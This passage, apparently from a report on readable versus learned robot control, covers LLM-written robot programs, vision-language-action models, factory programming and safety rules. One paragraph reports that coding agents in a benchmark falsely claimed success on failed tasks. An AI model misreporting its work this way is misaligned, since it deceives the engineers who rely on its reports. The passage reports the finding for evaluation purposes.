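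They then padded the programs with lines that had no effect on behaviour. Ten such lines lowered the agreement, the measure of readability, to 87%, and 23 lowered it to 73%, no better than the random pick.

Automatic search leaves useless code behind. One of the programs that Bosio and colleagues print, for catching a ball in a cup, makes a correction only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true, and a reader has to notice this to understand the program. Misleading names can also confuse readers. In their program for a running robot, the first eight readings are positions, but the code labels the fourth to sixth as velocities. Someone who trusts the labels will misunderstand what makes the robot run. Both programs are under 35 lines long, so shortness does not prevent such problems.

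The test measures only what GPT-4 can explain and rebuild, and a technician may know less about programming or more about the machine. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with human readers as the best evidence. Hu and colleagues showed their programs to 20 graduate students in computer science, who reported that they could understand the code, but saying this is easier than predicting what a program will do.

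*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) focuses on that harder standard, which researchers call simulatability, or whether a person can work out the action from the situation. It estimates simulatability with measurable proxies instead of human readers, and its conclusions are similar to those of earlier user studies. It finds that no single type of policy gives the best balance of readability and performance across tasks, so an engineer who wants both has to compare the options again for each new machine.

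## Robot arms controlled by code that language models write

A racing program gets a few numbers from the simulator, and its goal never changes. A robot arm in a kitchen has to find objects in camera images and carry out each new instruction. Engineers can write readable programs for such an arm, but the work is slow and each program usually fits only one task. Language models remove much of this development tax because they can write a new program in seconds.

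### Programs written on request

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the approach on several robots at Google. The language model's prompt listed the functions the code could call, such as finding an object or moving the gripper, and then gave a few example instructions, each written as a comment and followed by the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction came last, as another comment, and the model then wrote the code for it.

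One instruction was to keep moving a red block 5 cm to the right for as long as it lay to the left of a blue bowl. With simpler function names, the model's program looks like this:

```python
while position("red block").x < position("blue bowl").x:
    target = position("red block").shift_right(0.05)
    pick_and_place("red block", target)
```

The loop measures both positions on every pass, so it reacts to where the block ends up. But its logic doesn't change, so if the gripper cannot lift the block, the program repeats the same attempt forever because no line covers that case.

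When the code calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model to write it, along with any missing functions it calls in turn. Before anything runs, a filter rejects import statements and commands that would execute further code, which protects the computer more than it protects people near the arm.

The program is readable only as far as its function calls. The `position` function uses a neural network to find the named object in a camera image. An inspector can see that the program compares two positions but can't read how the network computed them.

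Liang and colleagues compared their programs with CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulated world of coloured blocks and bowls. On tasks like those CLIPort had trained on, the programs succeeded more often when the task had several steps (97% against 79%) and less often when it required precise spatial arrangements (89% against 97%). With unfamiliar objects and instructions, the programs succeeded in 80% of multi-step trials and 62% of spatial ones, while CLIPort almost never did. In this early test, readable code had a performance tax of eight percentage points on familiar spatial tasks and outperformed CLIPort on the other tasks.

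The tasks suited the method, however. Its programs can use only what the object detector can describe and the motions that someone has already built. Liang and colleagues doubted, for example, that the method could build a house from the blocks. They also could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an openly available example, learned from 970,000 such recordings (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, *CodeActionBench*, 2026). If the arm picks up the wrong cup, an engineer has no line of code to correct and must usually collect more data and train the model again.

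VLAs attracted researchers because much of what hands do is very hard to write as rules. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives folding shirts as an example of what VLAs do impressively. VLAs also handle oddly shaped objects, taps and drawers, on which controllers based on geometry tend to fail. In 2025 NVIDIA released a VLA called GR00T N1, Google released Gemini Robotics, and the start-up Physical Intelligence released π0.5 and then π0.6. By July 2026, according to *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), most robot-learning research was about general-purpose robots, and most of this work used VLAs. *GaP* adds that general-purpose robots still struggle to reach the reliability that industry needs.

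Vision-language-action models can score very high on familiar tasks. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.3% success across its four standard groups of tasks for a version of π0.5 trained on them. OpenVLA scored 76.5%. If a buyer's tasks resemble the training data, any readable alternative has to compete with the 95.3% figure.

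### How much the ready-made functions contribute

The three-line program above looks impressive partly because `pick_and_place` hides most of the difficulty. Fu and colleagues wanted to know how much of the success is due to the language model and how much to the people who wrote such functions. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven core tasks such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another.

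In the easiest setting, the models could call ready-made functions for whole operations, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. The next setting kept the functions but replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera images. The two hardest settings removed the ready-made functions, so the models had to combine basic operations, such as outlining an object in an image or calculating the joint angles that bring the gripper to a point. Only one of these two settings included examples of how to use the basic operations.

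The average success rate fell with each harder setting. In the hardest, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of code that seven of the researchers wrote using the same basic operations. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because they could test and debug their programs while each model had a single try.

Models did better when they could see the results of their code and write more. Showing them new camera images after each step made them do worse, but giving them a written description of what had changed helped a lot. Fu and colleagues combined these written descriptions with a library of nine reusable functions, taken from earlier successful programs, and with several candidate programs at each step. The resulting agent, CaP-Agent0, matched or beat the human-written code on four of the seven tasks without using the ready-made functions.

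The agent did especially well when things went wrong during a task. When a simulated humanoid robot had to find a radio and pick it up, the human-written program succeeded in 36% of 25 trials and the agent in 56%. The most common problem was that the robot came too close to the radio and lost sight of it. The agent moved the robot to get a better view, which the human-written program did not do reliably.

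CodeActionBench, by Lyu and colleagues, gives agents even less help. They get ordinary colour images without depth measurements, and no separate network finds objects or suggests grasps. The agents have to choose points in the images, work out where they lie in space and decide where to put the gripper. Across 25 simulated tasks, nine combinations of model and surrounding software had success rates from 2.7% to 73.3%. The best was GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 49.3%.

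Most of the nine scored poorly, and in 280 of the 491 failed attempts there was no sign that the gripper had reached the right place. But this benchmark is harder than the earlier ones, and the best combination solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in three tries. Each task had only one starting arrangement, so these scores do not measure how well an agent performs when the objects start somewhere else.

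### Moved objects and changed instructions

LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO made to test that kind of change, swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction so that the arm must handle a different object in the same scene. Fu and colleagues compared the code-writing agent CaP-Agent0 with the VLA π0.5 on 30 LIBERO-Pro tasks. When objects had moved, the agent succeeded in about 20% of trials and the VLA in about 25%. When the instruction had changed, the agent succeeded in about 16% and the VLA in about 1%.

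Neither system scores well enough to sell. The figures are most useful for showing how far a VLA's score can fall from the roughly 95% it gets on the unaltered tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that after such changes, their VLA often carried out the old instruction or moved the object towards where the target had been during training.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can lower a VLA's success rate. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tasks in which the instruction was to pick up an item and place it in the basket. When this was shortened to putting the item in the basket, the success rate of a VLA called VLA-0 fell from 97% to 75%. On the butter task, it fell from 96% to zero, although each reworded task had only ten trials.

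The weakness depends on training, however. Zhang and colleagues used a version of π0.5 trained on a larger set of LIBERO tasks. On the three groups of tasks that Fu and colleagues used, it succeeded in about 60% of trials with moved objects and 53% with changed instructions, which would have easily beaten CaP-Agent0.

Readable programs then improved even faster. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) reports 99% average success across 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks for programs written by Claude Opus 5.5. On these simulated tasks, readable code now outperforms VLAs, so it no longer carries a performance tax. This result is more interesting to a buyer who wants to inspect a robot's program, because each ASPIRE program is fixed before its final test.

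### Testing a program and then freezing it

A *frozen program* is fixed before use, so the code that runs is the same code that someone inspected. It can contain loops and branches and react to new measurements, but only in ways already written into it. ASPIRE and Graph-as-Policy (GaP), Chen and colleagues' system, both use language models to write and improve such programs. Once a program is frozen, the models play no part in choosing the robot's next action.

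ASPIRE runs a first attempt and records the inputs and outputs of each function call, with images from before and after. The coding agent uses this record to find the fault. In one test, a mobile robot could see a radio on a table but failed to approach it. The record showed that object recognition had worked, but the route planner kept rejecting destinations because they were within about 20 cm of the table's edge. The agent changed the program to try several directions of approach. Once a second agent had confirmed the repair, the repair went into a library for use in other tasks.

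The system also writes several different programs at once and keeps the best ones, so that it does not spend all its time fixing one bad idea. When a program succeeds often enough on a small set of practice arrangements, or the budget runs out, ASPIRE tests it on arrangements it has not seen. In the LIBERO-Pro tasks, a single program has to handle all of these new arrangements. In the household tasks with the mobile robot, however, ASPIRE keeps generating new blocks of code during the test, so its 100% success there is not evidence of how well frozen programs perform.

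GaP represents a program as a graph. Each node performs one operation, such as taking a picture or planning a grasp, and the connections show which nodes use each result. Before the robot moves, software can check that every node receives the right type of input. Language models then revise the graph in a simulator. For making popcorn on a stove, the first graph succeeded in only 33% of simulated trials because it could not pick up the pan properly. After changes that included gripping the pan by its handle, success rose to 94%. Without further changes, the graph then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot.

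With real groceries, GaP's graphs fetched the requested item in all 25 trials and packed 28 of 30 items. In simulation, they scored 95% on unaltered LIBERO tasks with everyday objects, compared with 96% and 97% for two VLAs. When the objects swapped places, GaP still scored 95%, while the VLAs scored only 24% and 43%. However, GaP had the advantage of being given three-dimensional models of the objects and the range of positions in which they could appear. It may be reasonable to assume this information is available in a fixed workplace, but not in an unfamiliar kitchen.

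Several GaP nodes are neural networks that find objects and plan grasps. A person can read the order of operations and the rules for recovering from failures, but not everything inside each operation. GaP is also slow. It took an average of 67 seconds to pick and place one item on the real robot, while Chen and colleagues put the industrial standard at about 7 seconds.

### An agent that keeps rewriting its code

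The most important experiment for frozen programs comes from a paper that proposes an alternative to them, *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, a general-purpose coding agent controls a real robot arm for the whole task. The agent requests camera images, writes and runs a script to interpret them, moves the arm, checks the result and decides what to write next. It receives no training for the task. Because it has no fixed program, it is called the *live agent* here.

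One test was to assemble two or four pairs of parts after watching a video of a person doing it. Another was to build a pyramid of blocks from a picture. The researchers adapted GaP and ASPIRE to the same arm and had all three systems use GPT-6 Astra. They let GaP revise its graphs in simulation, and let ASPIRE develop its programs in simulation and then improve them on the real arm before freezing them. The table gives successful trials on the real arm, with the live agent's average time and model fees per success.

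| Task | Frozen GaP graph | Frozen ASPIRE program | Live agent | Live agent's time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pair assembly | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 9.2 minutes, $4.47 |
| Four-pair assembly | 0/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 | 37.2 minutes, $16.62 |
| Block pyramid | 0/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 21.6 minutes, $11.69 |

Five trials are too few to show whether the difference between two successes and five is real, but the differences in the other two rows are much too large to be due to chance.

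In simulation, the ASPIRE programs had succeeded 25 times out of 25 on two of these tasks and 20 out of 25 on the third. Practice on the real arm did not fully correct for the differences between the simulation and the real world. Jia and colleagues suggest that a fixed program may adapt poorly when objects start in different places or an action has an unexpected result. GaP's graphs often failed even in simulation, because the system could not find joint angles that reached the target or could not recognise a part.

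One assembly shows what a frozen program misses. A tube fell over when the gripper released it. The live agent noticed this in a new image, picked the tube up again at a tilt of 15 degrees, lowered it upright, and moved the gripper away to check that it stayed standing. Before inserting a pin, the agent enlarged the camera image to see whether the parts lined up. An engineer could write these steps into a program, but only after thinking of them or seeing the problems happen.

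Frozen programs may not be as bad as the table suggests. Jia and colleagues tested their own system against rivals that they had adapted to an unfamiliar arm. GaP had succeeded in most of its real trials when its own developers ran it. Its real tasks also included plugging in USB-C cables, which needs some precision, and it completed 121 of 130 insertions. But those graphs used insertion functions prepared for the task, with limits on force and a rule for probing around the socket. It seems likely that frozen programs can do precise work when someone has prepared suitable functions, and do badly otherwise.

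Naouali and colleagues isolated the effect of rewriting more cleanly, though only in simulation. Their system, VLCP, normally has a language model write new control code every 50 steps of a 500-step task. They compared this with running only the first program for the whole task. Everything else stayed the same, including the model and the use of exact object positions from the simulator. Over 57 tasks, the success rate was 3.5% with a single program and 35.1% with rewriting.

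The improvement came from cases such as a gripper closing just short of an object. The robot missed at least one grasp in this way in 55 of the 75 picking episodes examined, and in 15 of those 55, later code succeeded in lifting the object. The system ran each of the 57 tasks only once, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance. The comparison still puts frozen code at a large disadvantage, because nobody had tested the single program before using it. With testing and repair before the program was frozen, ASPIRE scored 99% on other simulated tasks.

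### From failed trials to minutes and dollars

At the start of 2026, the main disadvantage of using model-written code instead of a VLA or a human-written program was that more trials failed. With the live agent, most trials succeed, but each one takes more time and money. Leike's way of measuring a performance tax, in extra computing, suits these agents well because they succeed by doing extra computing during the task.

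The delay comes mostly from the language model. In one four-pair assembly that took 48.6 minutes, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the arm's movements took 24%. A VLA avoids these pauses because it produces motions directly from each new set of images. VLCP pauses for a language model only about ten times per task, but a typical pause lasts 19 seconds, which is acceptable for a block on a table but far too long for catching something that has started to fall.

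Jia and colleagues also built a faster version. Their agent submits short batches of measurements and movements, and the software interrupts a batch if a measurement fails or the arm ends up in the wrong place. The faster version also reuses position estimates until contact with an object may have made them inaccurate. It completed four-pair assembly in 7.6 minutes for $3.82 and the pyramid in 10.0 minutes for $4.19, succeeding in all five attempts at each. The time for four-pair assembly fell by four fifths, with no sign of a lower success rate.

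Most of the money spent on a frozen program goes into preparing it. For two-pair assembly, ASPIRE needed about 62 minutes of preparation and $18.90 in model fees. After that, a successful run took 2.9 minutes and used no coding model. If the program always worked, its total fees would be lower than the original live agent's from the fifth assembly, and its total time from the tenth.

Preparation for the pyramid cost $78.13 and took about four and a half hours. A program that always worked would recover that cost by the seventh pyramid compared with the original agent, or by the nineteenth compared with the faster version. The time saving is less certain. ASPIRE's only successful pyramid took 9.2 minutes, only slightly less than the faster agent's 10.0, so it would take about 340 pyramids to make up the preparation time.

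These programs did not always work, and a program that builds the pyramid in only one of ten attempts is worth very little, however little it costs to run. But the calculation shows which buyers might want a frozen program once it is reliable. A workshop that repeats one assembly thousands of times can spend a lot on preparation, while the owner of a household robot that gets a new task every hour cannot. Differences of this kind between buyers allow niche survival.

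The live agent's fees will probably fall too. Jia and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.6, on 5,658 successful simulated runs by GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.6's success rate on test tasks from VLA-Arena, a collection of simulated tasks for evaluating VLAs, rose from 0.8% to 57.5%. Without this training, a newer open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, packed four objects into a box in all five real-world trials. It took about ten minutes per trial, compared with seven for GPT-6 Astra, but it ran on local computers with no fee per use.

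It is less clear how the live agent compares with VLAs on the same tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent scored 70.6% on VLA-Arena and 82.5% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. On RoboTwin, Zhang and colleagues measured 47.9% for π0.5 and 50.4% for another VLA, LingBot-VLA. But their test required the VLAs to transfer from tidy scenes to randomly altered ones, and the live agent's test may have been easier. The gap of more than 30 percentage points suggests that the agent performs better, but does not establish by how much.

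### What an inspector can still read

The live agent closes the gap in success rate by writing new scripts as it works instead of running a fixed program. Each script is ordinary Python that a person can read, so in that narrow sense the control is as readable as it was in 2022. But a neural network with billions of weights determines which script comes next, and there is no written account of how it will choose.

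An inspector can read a frozen program before the robot moves and look for a case that would end badly. The live agent had no line about tilting a fallen tube by 15 degrees before the assembly began, so nobody could have approved or forbidden it in advance. Afterwards, an engineer can read the scripts, images and commands to find out what happened, which helps with repairs and questions of blame and is more than a VLA offers. But the engineer still can't predict from them what the agent will do the next time a tube falls over.

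A person could in principle approve each script as the agent writes it. That would lengthen a task that already takes many minutes, and the person would have to judge each script without knowing what the next one will do.

The robot's behaviour also depends on which model is used. On the two-pair assembly, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all five trials, Claude Fable 5.1 in three, GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. If a supplier replaced the model, a factory's robot could therefore behave quite differently even though nobody had edited a program.

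The agent's own account of its work can be wrong as well. In CodeActionBench, agents state at the end whether they think they succeeded, and a hidden check determines whether they did. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one kind of surrounding software and 11 of 41 with another. Engineers therefore still need to check the finished work separately.

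Part of the system does stay fixed. In Jia and colleagues' setup, the agent requests a position for the gripper, and conventional control software plans the movement within limits on the workspace and the motion. An engineer can inspect and test those limits before use, whatever the agent later writes. The limits can keep the arm away from a person on the other side of a barrier, but they can't detect whether the agent has put the wrong part in the right place or gripped something it should have left alone.

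In the buyer's choice described at the start, both g and r are smaller for the live agent than for a frozen program. The agent loses much less performance, but its readability also saves less. That may suit a buyer who wants readable code mainly to find faults after a failure. If a regulator requires someone to approve the robot's behaviour in advance, a record of the scripts is a poor substitute for a program.

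### Agents that use a VLA as a tool

Zhang and colleagues' Harness VLA combines language models' ability to work out which object an instruction refers to with VLAs' skill at the last few centimetres of a grasp. Its planner is a coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, that can choose from a fixed list of seven commands. Six are conventional movements, such as moving to a point, turning the wrist or opening the gripper. The seventh briefly hands control to a VLA.

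To put a carton of milk in a basket, the planner finds the carton in the image and moves the gripper near it with a conventional command. It then calls the VLA to grasp the carton. If the gripper is still empty, the planner moves it back and calls the VLA again. Once the gripper holds the carton, the planner uses conventional commands to move the carton to the basket and release it. The VLA is therefore used mostly in situations that resemble its training, even when the carton is in an unfamiliar place.

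The VLA's weights stay the same, so comparing the results with those of the VLA alone shows what the planner adds. The table gives success rates for the better-performing planner in each set of tasks.

| Tasks | VLA alone | VLA with planner |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unaltered | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro, altered | 50.0% | 82.4% |
| RoboCasa365, household kitchens | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 50.4% | 58.4% |

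The planner barely changes performance on familiar tasks but improves it substantially on altered tasks and in kitchens. The improvement on RoboTwin is smaller, probably because more of its tasks depend on what happens during contact, when the VLA is still in control.

Part of the improvement comes from practice. For LIBERO-Pro, the planner first solved each task in one arrangement and stored the successful list of commands. Without this memory, its success on one group of tasks with moved objects dropped from 87% to 31%. With changed instructions, its success dropped only from 87% to 79%, so the planner apparently needs practice to find a reliable way of moving but not to interpret a new request.

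This hybrid is less readable than one in which a readable program supervises a neural network. A person can read the commands that the planner sends to the VLA, and the fixed list limits what those commands can be. But the planner, which chooses the next command, and the VLA, which controls how the fingers move, are both opaque models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version called Flash Mode, which runs without the planner and replays a stored list of commands in a fixed order. A network finds the relevant objects in the new images, and the software adjusts the positions in the list to match. Simple checks detect a failed grasp and allow a few retries. An inspector can read the entire sequence in advance, but not the VLA's movements within it.

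Flash Mode, which runs a stored list of steps, succeeded in 72.6% of 800 LIBERO-Pro trials, compared with 78.5% for a Codex planner that reasoned at length during each task. Using the stored list avoided almost nine minutes of planning per trial but lowered the success rate by about six percentage points. The true loss is probably larger, because the researchers chose the best list for each task using the same trials on which they reported its success. Flash Mode works only for tasks whose steps keep the same order, and it needs the live planner again when something happens that the list does not cover.

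## Factory robots and hand-written programs

Factories have used robots since the 1960s for jobs repeated thousands of times, which suit a program fixed in advance. Engineers write these programs by hand, in languages that a trained technician can read. This long use makes factories a natural place to look for readable control surviving in a niche. But buyers may keep readable programs because they value being able to read them, or because they have nothing better to replace them with.

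### How engineers program an arm

An engineer usually starts by teaching the robot positions. She uses a teach pendant, a handheld screen with buttons or a joystick, to move the arm to a useful point, such as just above a box on a conveyor, and the robot's controller stores the position. She then writes a program that moves the arm between the stored points. Each large manufacturer has its own language (ABB's is RAPID and KUKA's is KRL), but the instructions are similar. A typical program moves the gripper in a straight line to point 3 at 500 mm per second, closes it, and waits for a sensor to switch on.

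The arm works alongside other machines in an area called a cell. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, runs the conveyors and signals the arm to start. Many PLC programs are in ladder logic, a notation whose designers made it look like a wiring diagram so that the electricians who had maintained the older relay circuits could read it.

A separate safety controller monitors the emergency-stop buttons, the gate switches and the light curtains, which are rows of beams that detect a person stepping through. It stops the arm when someone gets too close, whatever the task program is doing.

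Consider an invented palletising cell, in which an arm stacks identical cartons on a pallet measuring 1,200 by 800 mm. Each carton is 300 mm wide, 400 mm long and 250 mm high, so eight fill a layer exactly and six layers hold 48. The engineer teaches the pick-up point and one corner of the pallet, and the program calculates everything else. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

```python
for n in range(48):
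    layer, spot = divmod(n, 8)
    row, column = divmod(spot, 4)
    x = 150 + 300 * column
    y = 200 + 400 * row
    z = 250 * (layer + 1)
    wait_for("carton ready")
    pick_up()
    put_down(x, y, z)
```

The `divmod` function divides one number by another and returns the quotient and the remainder. For the 30th carton, n is 29, or three full layers of eight plus five cartons. The carton goes in the fourth layer, in the second row and second column, with its centre 450 mm along the pallet and 600 mm across, and its top 1,000 mm up. A real program would also set speeds and add a point above each carton, so that the arm comes down vertically and does not knock over the stack.

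A technician can use these lines to find faults. If every carton lands 10 mm too far along, someone has probably bumped the pallet or taught the corner badly. If the error grows from one column to the next, the supplier has probably changed the carton's width, and the 300 needs correcting. If the arm stops and the pendant shows that the program is waiting for the vacuum sensor, a suction cup is probably worn.

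Real factory programs can be much harder to read than this one. A line that has run for fifteen years may depend on hundreds of bare coordinates and on patches by people who have since left. The buyer usually can't inspect the manufacturer's software, which turns each instruction into currents for the motors. The technician can still read the sequence of the task, which is enough for most repairs.

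### Five million robots and a missing figure

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 354,000 of them in China. The federation, a trade body, expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

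These totals do not separate robots with fixed programs from robots with learned control, and no other public count seems to either. If every robot installed in 2025 used a learned policy and no older robot did, learned policies would control about 12% of the total. This is only a rough upper limit, because factories can refit older robots.

The true share is probably far lower. In a position paper on AI, the International Federation of Robotics describes reinforcement learning as "still emerging in industrial settings", though increasingly common for planning movements and grasping. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the robots of the past decade ran pre-programmed workflows in structured places such as assembly lines. It seems safe to conclude that the great majority of industrial robots still run fixed programs, but any exact percentage would be a guess.

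A proper count would also need a definition of an AI-controlled robot. If a neural network finds a part in a camera image and passes its coordinates to a hand-written program that makes the robot pick up the part, a survey could reasonably count the robot as either AI-controlled or conventionally programmed.

### Why the readable program can be the best one

The best policy for stacking identical cartons is close to a fixed list of movements, which robot manufacturers' programming languages were designed to express. If a learning system found a faster path between conveyor and pallet, an engineer could store that path as a few more points in the program. The performance tax on a hand-written program is therefore close to zero, and it can be negative because a learned policy may add errors to a task that had almost none.

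Small error rates matter a lot at factory speeds. Suppose the palletising cell moves a carton every six seconds, or 600 an hour, and each failure stops it for five minutes while somebody clears the jam.

| Failure rate | Time lost per 600 cartons | Cartons per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 minutes | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 minutes | 571 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 seconds | 597 |

A success rate of 99% is an excellent result in robotics research, but in this cell it would cut output by a third if a person had to fix each failure. If the robot can notice a dropped carton and try again in another six seconds, the same failure rate cuts output by only about 1%. A factory manager should therefore care less about how often a learned policy fails than about how often a person has to intervene.

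The newer methods are also slower. Chen and colleagues tested graphs written by language models and found that they took roughly ten times as long per item as the industrial standard.

The main cost of a hand-written program is preparing it, which is a development tax. Suppose preparing a program for a new product costs €1,800 more than adapting a learned policy, and the program then saves 5 cents on each item through fewer errors and faster work. The program pays for itself after 1,800 / 0.05 = 36,000 items, or 60 hours of work in the palletising cell. A drinks company that ships the same carton all year will hardly notice the cost, but a workshop that makes 200 of each part before changing to another will never recover it.

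If learned policies improve until the program saves only 1 cent per item, this break-even point rises to 180,000 items, and fewer jobs justify a hand-written program. If language models write most of the code and cut the extra preparation cost to €300, it falls to 6,000 items at the original saving, which makes hand-written programs worthwhile for smaller production runs. The federation expects easier programming to open automation to new groups of customers.

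### Persistence that costs nothing

A buyer keeps a readable program when r + e ≥ g. If the program performs as well as the opaque alternative, g is zero, and she keeps it even if readability is worth nothing to her. Because of this *costless persistence*, the existence of five million programmed robots does not show that the market pays for transparency. In *costly persistence*, a buyer turns down better performance from an opaque controller to keep a program that her staff can read. Only costly persistence would count against the argument from competition, because that argument is about designs that carry a tax.

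In a realistic case, a palletising cell might run for 160 hours a month, and a neural policy would make it 2% faster, which is worth 3.2 hours of extra production. But each fault would take an hour longer to diagnose, because nobody could look up which step went wrong. The factory should switch if it has two faults a month but keep the hand-written program if it has four, because it would then lose more time than it gained. Many plants may well have enough faults to justify keeping the program, though public evidence of a buyer who faced this choice and did so is hard to find.

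Ladder logic is a fairly close example of buyers voluntarily accepting a development tax for interpretability. It is clumsy for arithmetic and loops, and many programmable logic controllers also accept text languages that handle both better. Plants that insist on ladder logic accept extra programming work so that their electricians can trace faults. But the alternative they turn down is another readable language, so their choice does not show what they would give up to avoid a neural network.

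Buyers of collaborative robots, or cobots, accept a performance tax, but this is no evidence of demand for readable code. Cobots work beside people, often without a fence, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that limits on pressure and force keep contact with a person from causing injury. Staying within these limits generally means moving more slowly. In return, buyers get physical safety and save floor space. They would get the same benefits if a neural network chose the movements, provided the limits stayed in place.

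Visual inspection, by contrast, has shifted from readable rules towards learned systems. Factories used to detect defects with hand-set rules about brightness, edges and dimensions, which an engineer could read and adjust. Learned systems cope better with scratches and stains that vary in appearance, and the federation's position paper calls supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, common in defect detection and quality inspection. IIoT World's *Smart Factory 2026* reports a survey by the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, in which 41% of manufacturers were prioritising AI vision for 2026, more than for any other emerging technology in the survey. Buyers in the same industry, often in the same building, have accepted opaque systems where those systems perform better, which suggests that they keep readable task programs mostly because the programs are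 good at the task.

Habit could also explain some of the persistence of hand-written programs. A robot can work for ten years or more, and a plant that has trained its technicians in one manufacturer's language has good reason not to change. A buyer who is slow to switch can look just like one who is willing to give up performance for transparency. Once the old robots wore out, probably only the slow buyer would choose learned control.

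### Where learned control has entered

Learned control is most promising for jobs where each object may differ from the last. In a warehouse, an arm may have to take a shampoo bottle from a mixed bin and then a bag of rice, and nobody can program a position in advance for every item in every pose. In a common arrangement, a neural network scores possible places to grip in the camera image, conventional software moves the arm to the best one, and a vacuum or weight sensor detects whether the arm has picked anything up. If not, the program tries the next-best place. Kitting, the collecting of parts for one product into a tray, presents the same problem when the parts arrive loose.

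In this hybrid design, the network selects the grip, and readable code handles the order of steps and the retries. A technician can see that the arm tried three places and failed at all three, but not why the network selected them. The code also limits the disruption from the network's mistakes, because the arm tries again after a failed grip instead of stopping.

Humanoid robots are a more ambitious attempt to bring learned control into factories. Their makers hope to use them for complex assembly and for moving goods in buildings designed for people, where a fixed arm would need a new layout. The International Federation of Robotics says in its trends for 2026 that humanoids still have to prove their reliability and efficiency. Demand is modest so far, and IIoT World's *2026 Smart Factory Outlook* puts interest in them at 13% for 2026. Interest in large language models rose from 16% to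 35% in one year, but mainly for managing knowledge and assisting workers, uses that don't change how the robots are controlled.

These percentages measure interest and plans. A comparison with the palletising table would need the number of parts an hour a learned policy handles in production and how often a person has to step in. A pilot can also have a high success rate while an engineer stands beside the robot all day, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of supervision.

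Sales of mobile robots are growing faster than sales of industrial ones. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that shipments of professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025, to almost 250,000, of which 117,000 were transport and logistics machines. Installations of industrial robots grew by 11%. Mobile robots work in less orderly surroundings than welding arms do, so learned methods are more useful to them, but these figures do not separate robots with learned control from those with programmed control.

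On this evidence, the use of hand-written programs is still growing in absolute terms, because factories add robots every year and most of the new ones probably run fixed programs. Their share of all robot work may be falling. The federation attributes part of the expected growth to AI, machine vision and sensing, which make robots practical for jobs that people used to do by hand. When a learned policy takes over mixed picking, it replaces a person, and the nearby palletising program stays in use. Hand-written programs would lose existing work if factories began replacing them with learned policies in repetitive cells, but there is no clear sign of that yet.

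### Safety rules and the separate safety layer

When a factory robot fails, the buyer bears most of the cost in lost output and damaged goods, but workers can be injured. Members of the public are rarely at risk, because the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers workplaces that exclude them. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions. IBF Solutions lists an emergency stop, a protective stop triggered when someone enters the danger area, and a function that limits the robot's speed to 250 mm per second. Each has a default level of reliability, and a designer who wants a different level must do a fuller risk assessment. Among the main changes to the part on robots themselves, ISO (2025) lists cybersecurity and a new class of low-force robots, but nothing about machine learning.

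The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, covers learned safety functions. If a safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it, and the machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms, so it is open to argument whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that more detailed AI requirements must apply by August 2028. These rules make conventional, readable code the easier choice for the safety controller, but they give a factory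 much less reason to keep such code for the task program. Under amendments to the EU's AI Act published by the Council of the European Union (2026), AI used only for automation or performance, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component, although a component whose failure endangers people still does. If the fence, the light curtain and the safety controller keep people safe whatever the arm does, a factory could replace the palletising program with a neural network without changing its readable safety code.

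## Self-driving cars that combine learned driving with readable checks

Self-driving cars share the road with cyclists and pedestrians who had no say in their design, whereas a factory can put a fence around a robot arm. Cars are therefore a better test than factories of what happens when an opaque system can injure outsiders. They also provide examples of hybrid designs in commercial use.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

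Early self-driving cars divided driving into modules. *Perception* turned camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 4 metres a second. *Prediction* estimated where each object would be over the next few seconds. *Planning* chose a path and a speed, largely by rules that engineers had written, and *control* turned the path into steering and braking. Perception came to rely on neural networks, so engineers couldn't read the whole system, but they could read the list of objects and the rules that used it.

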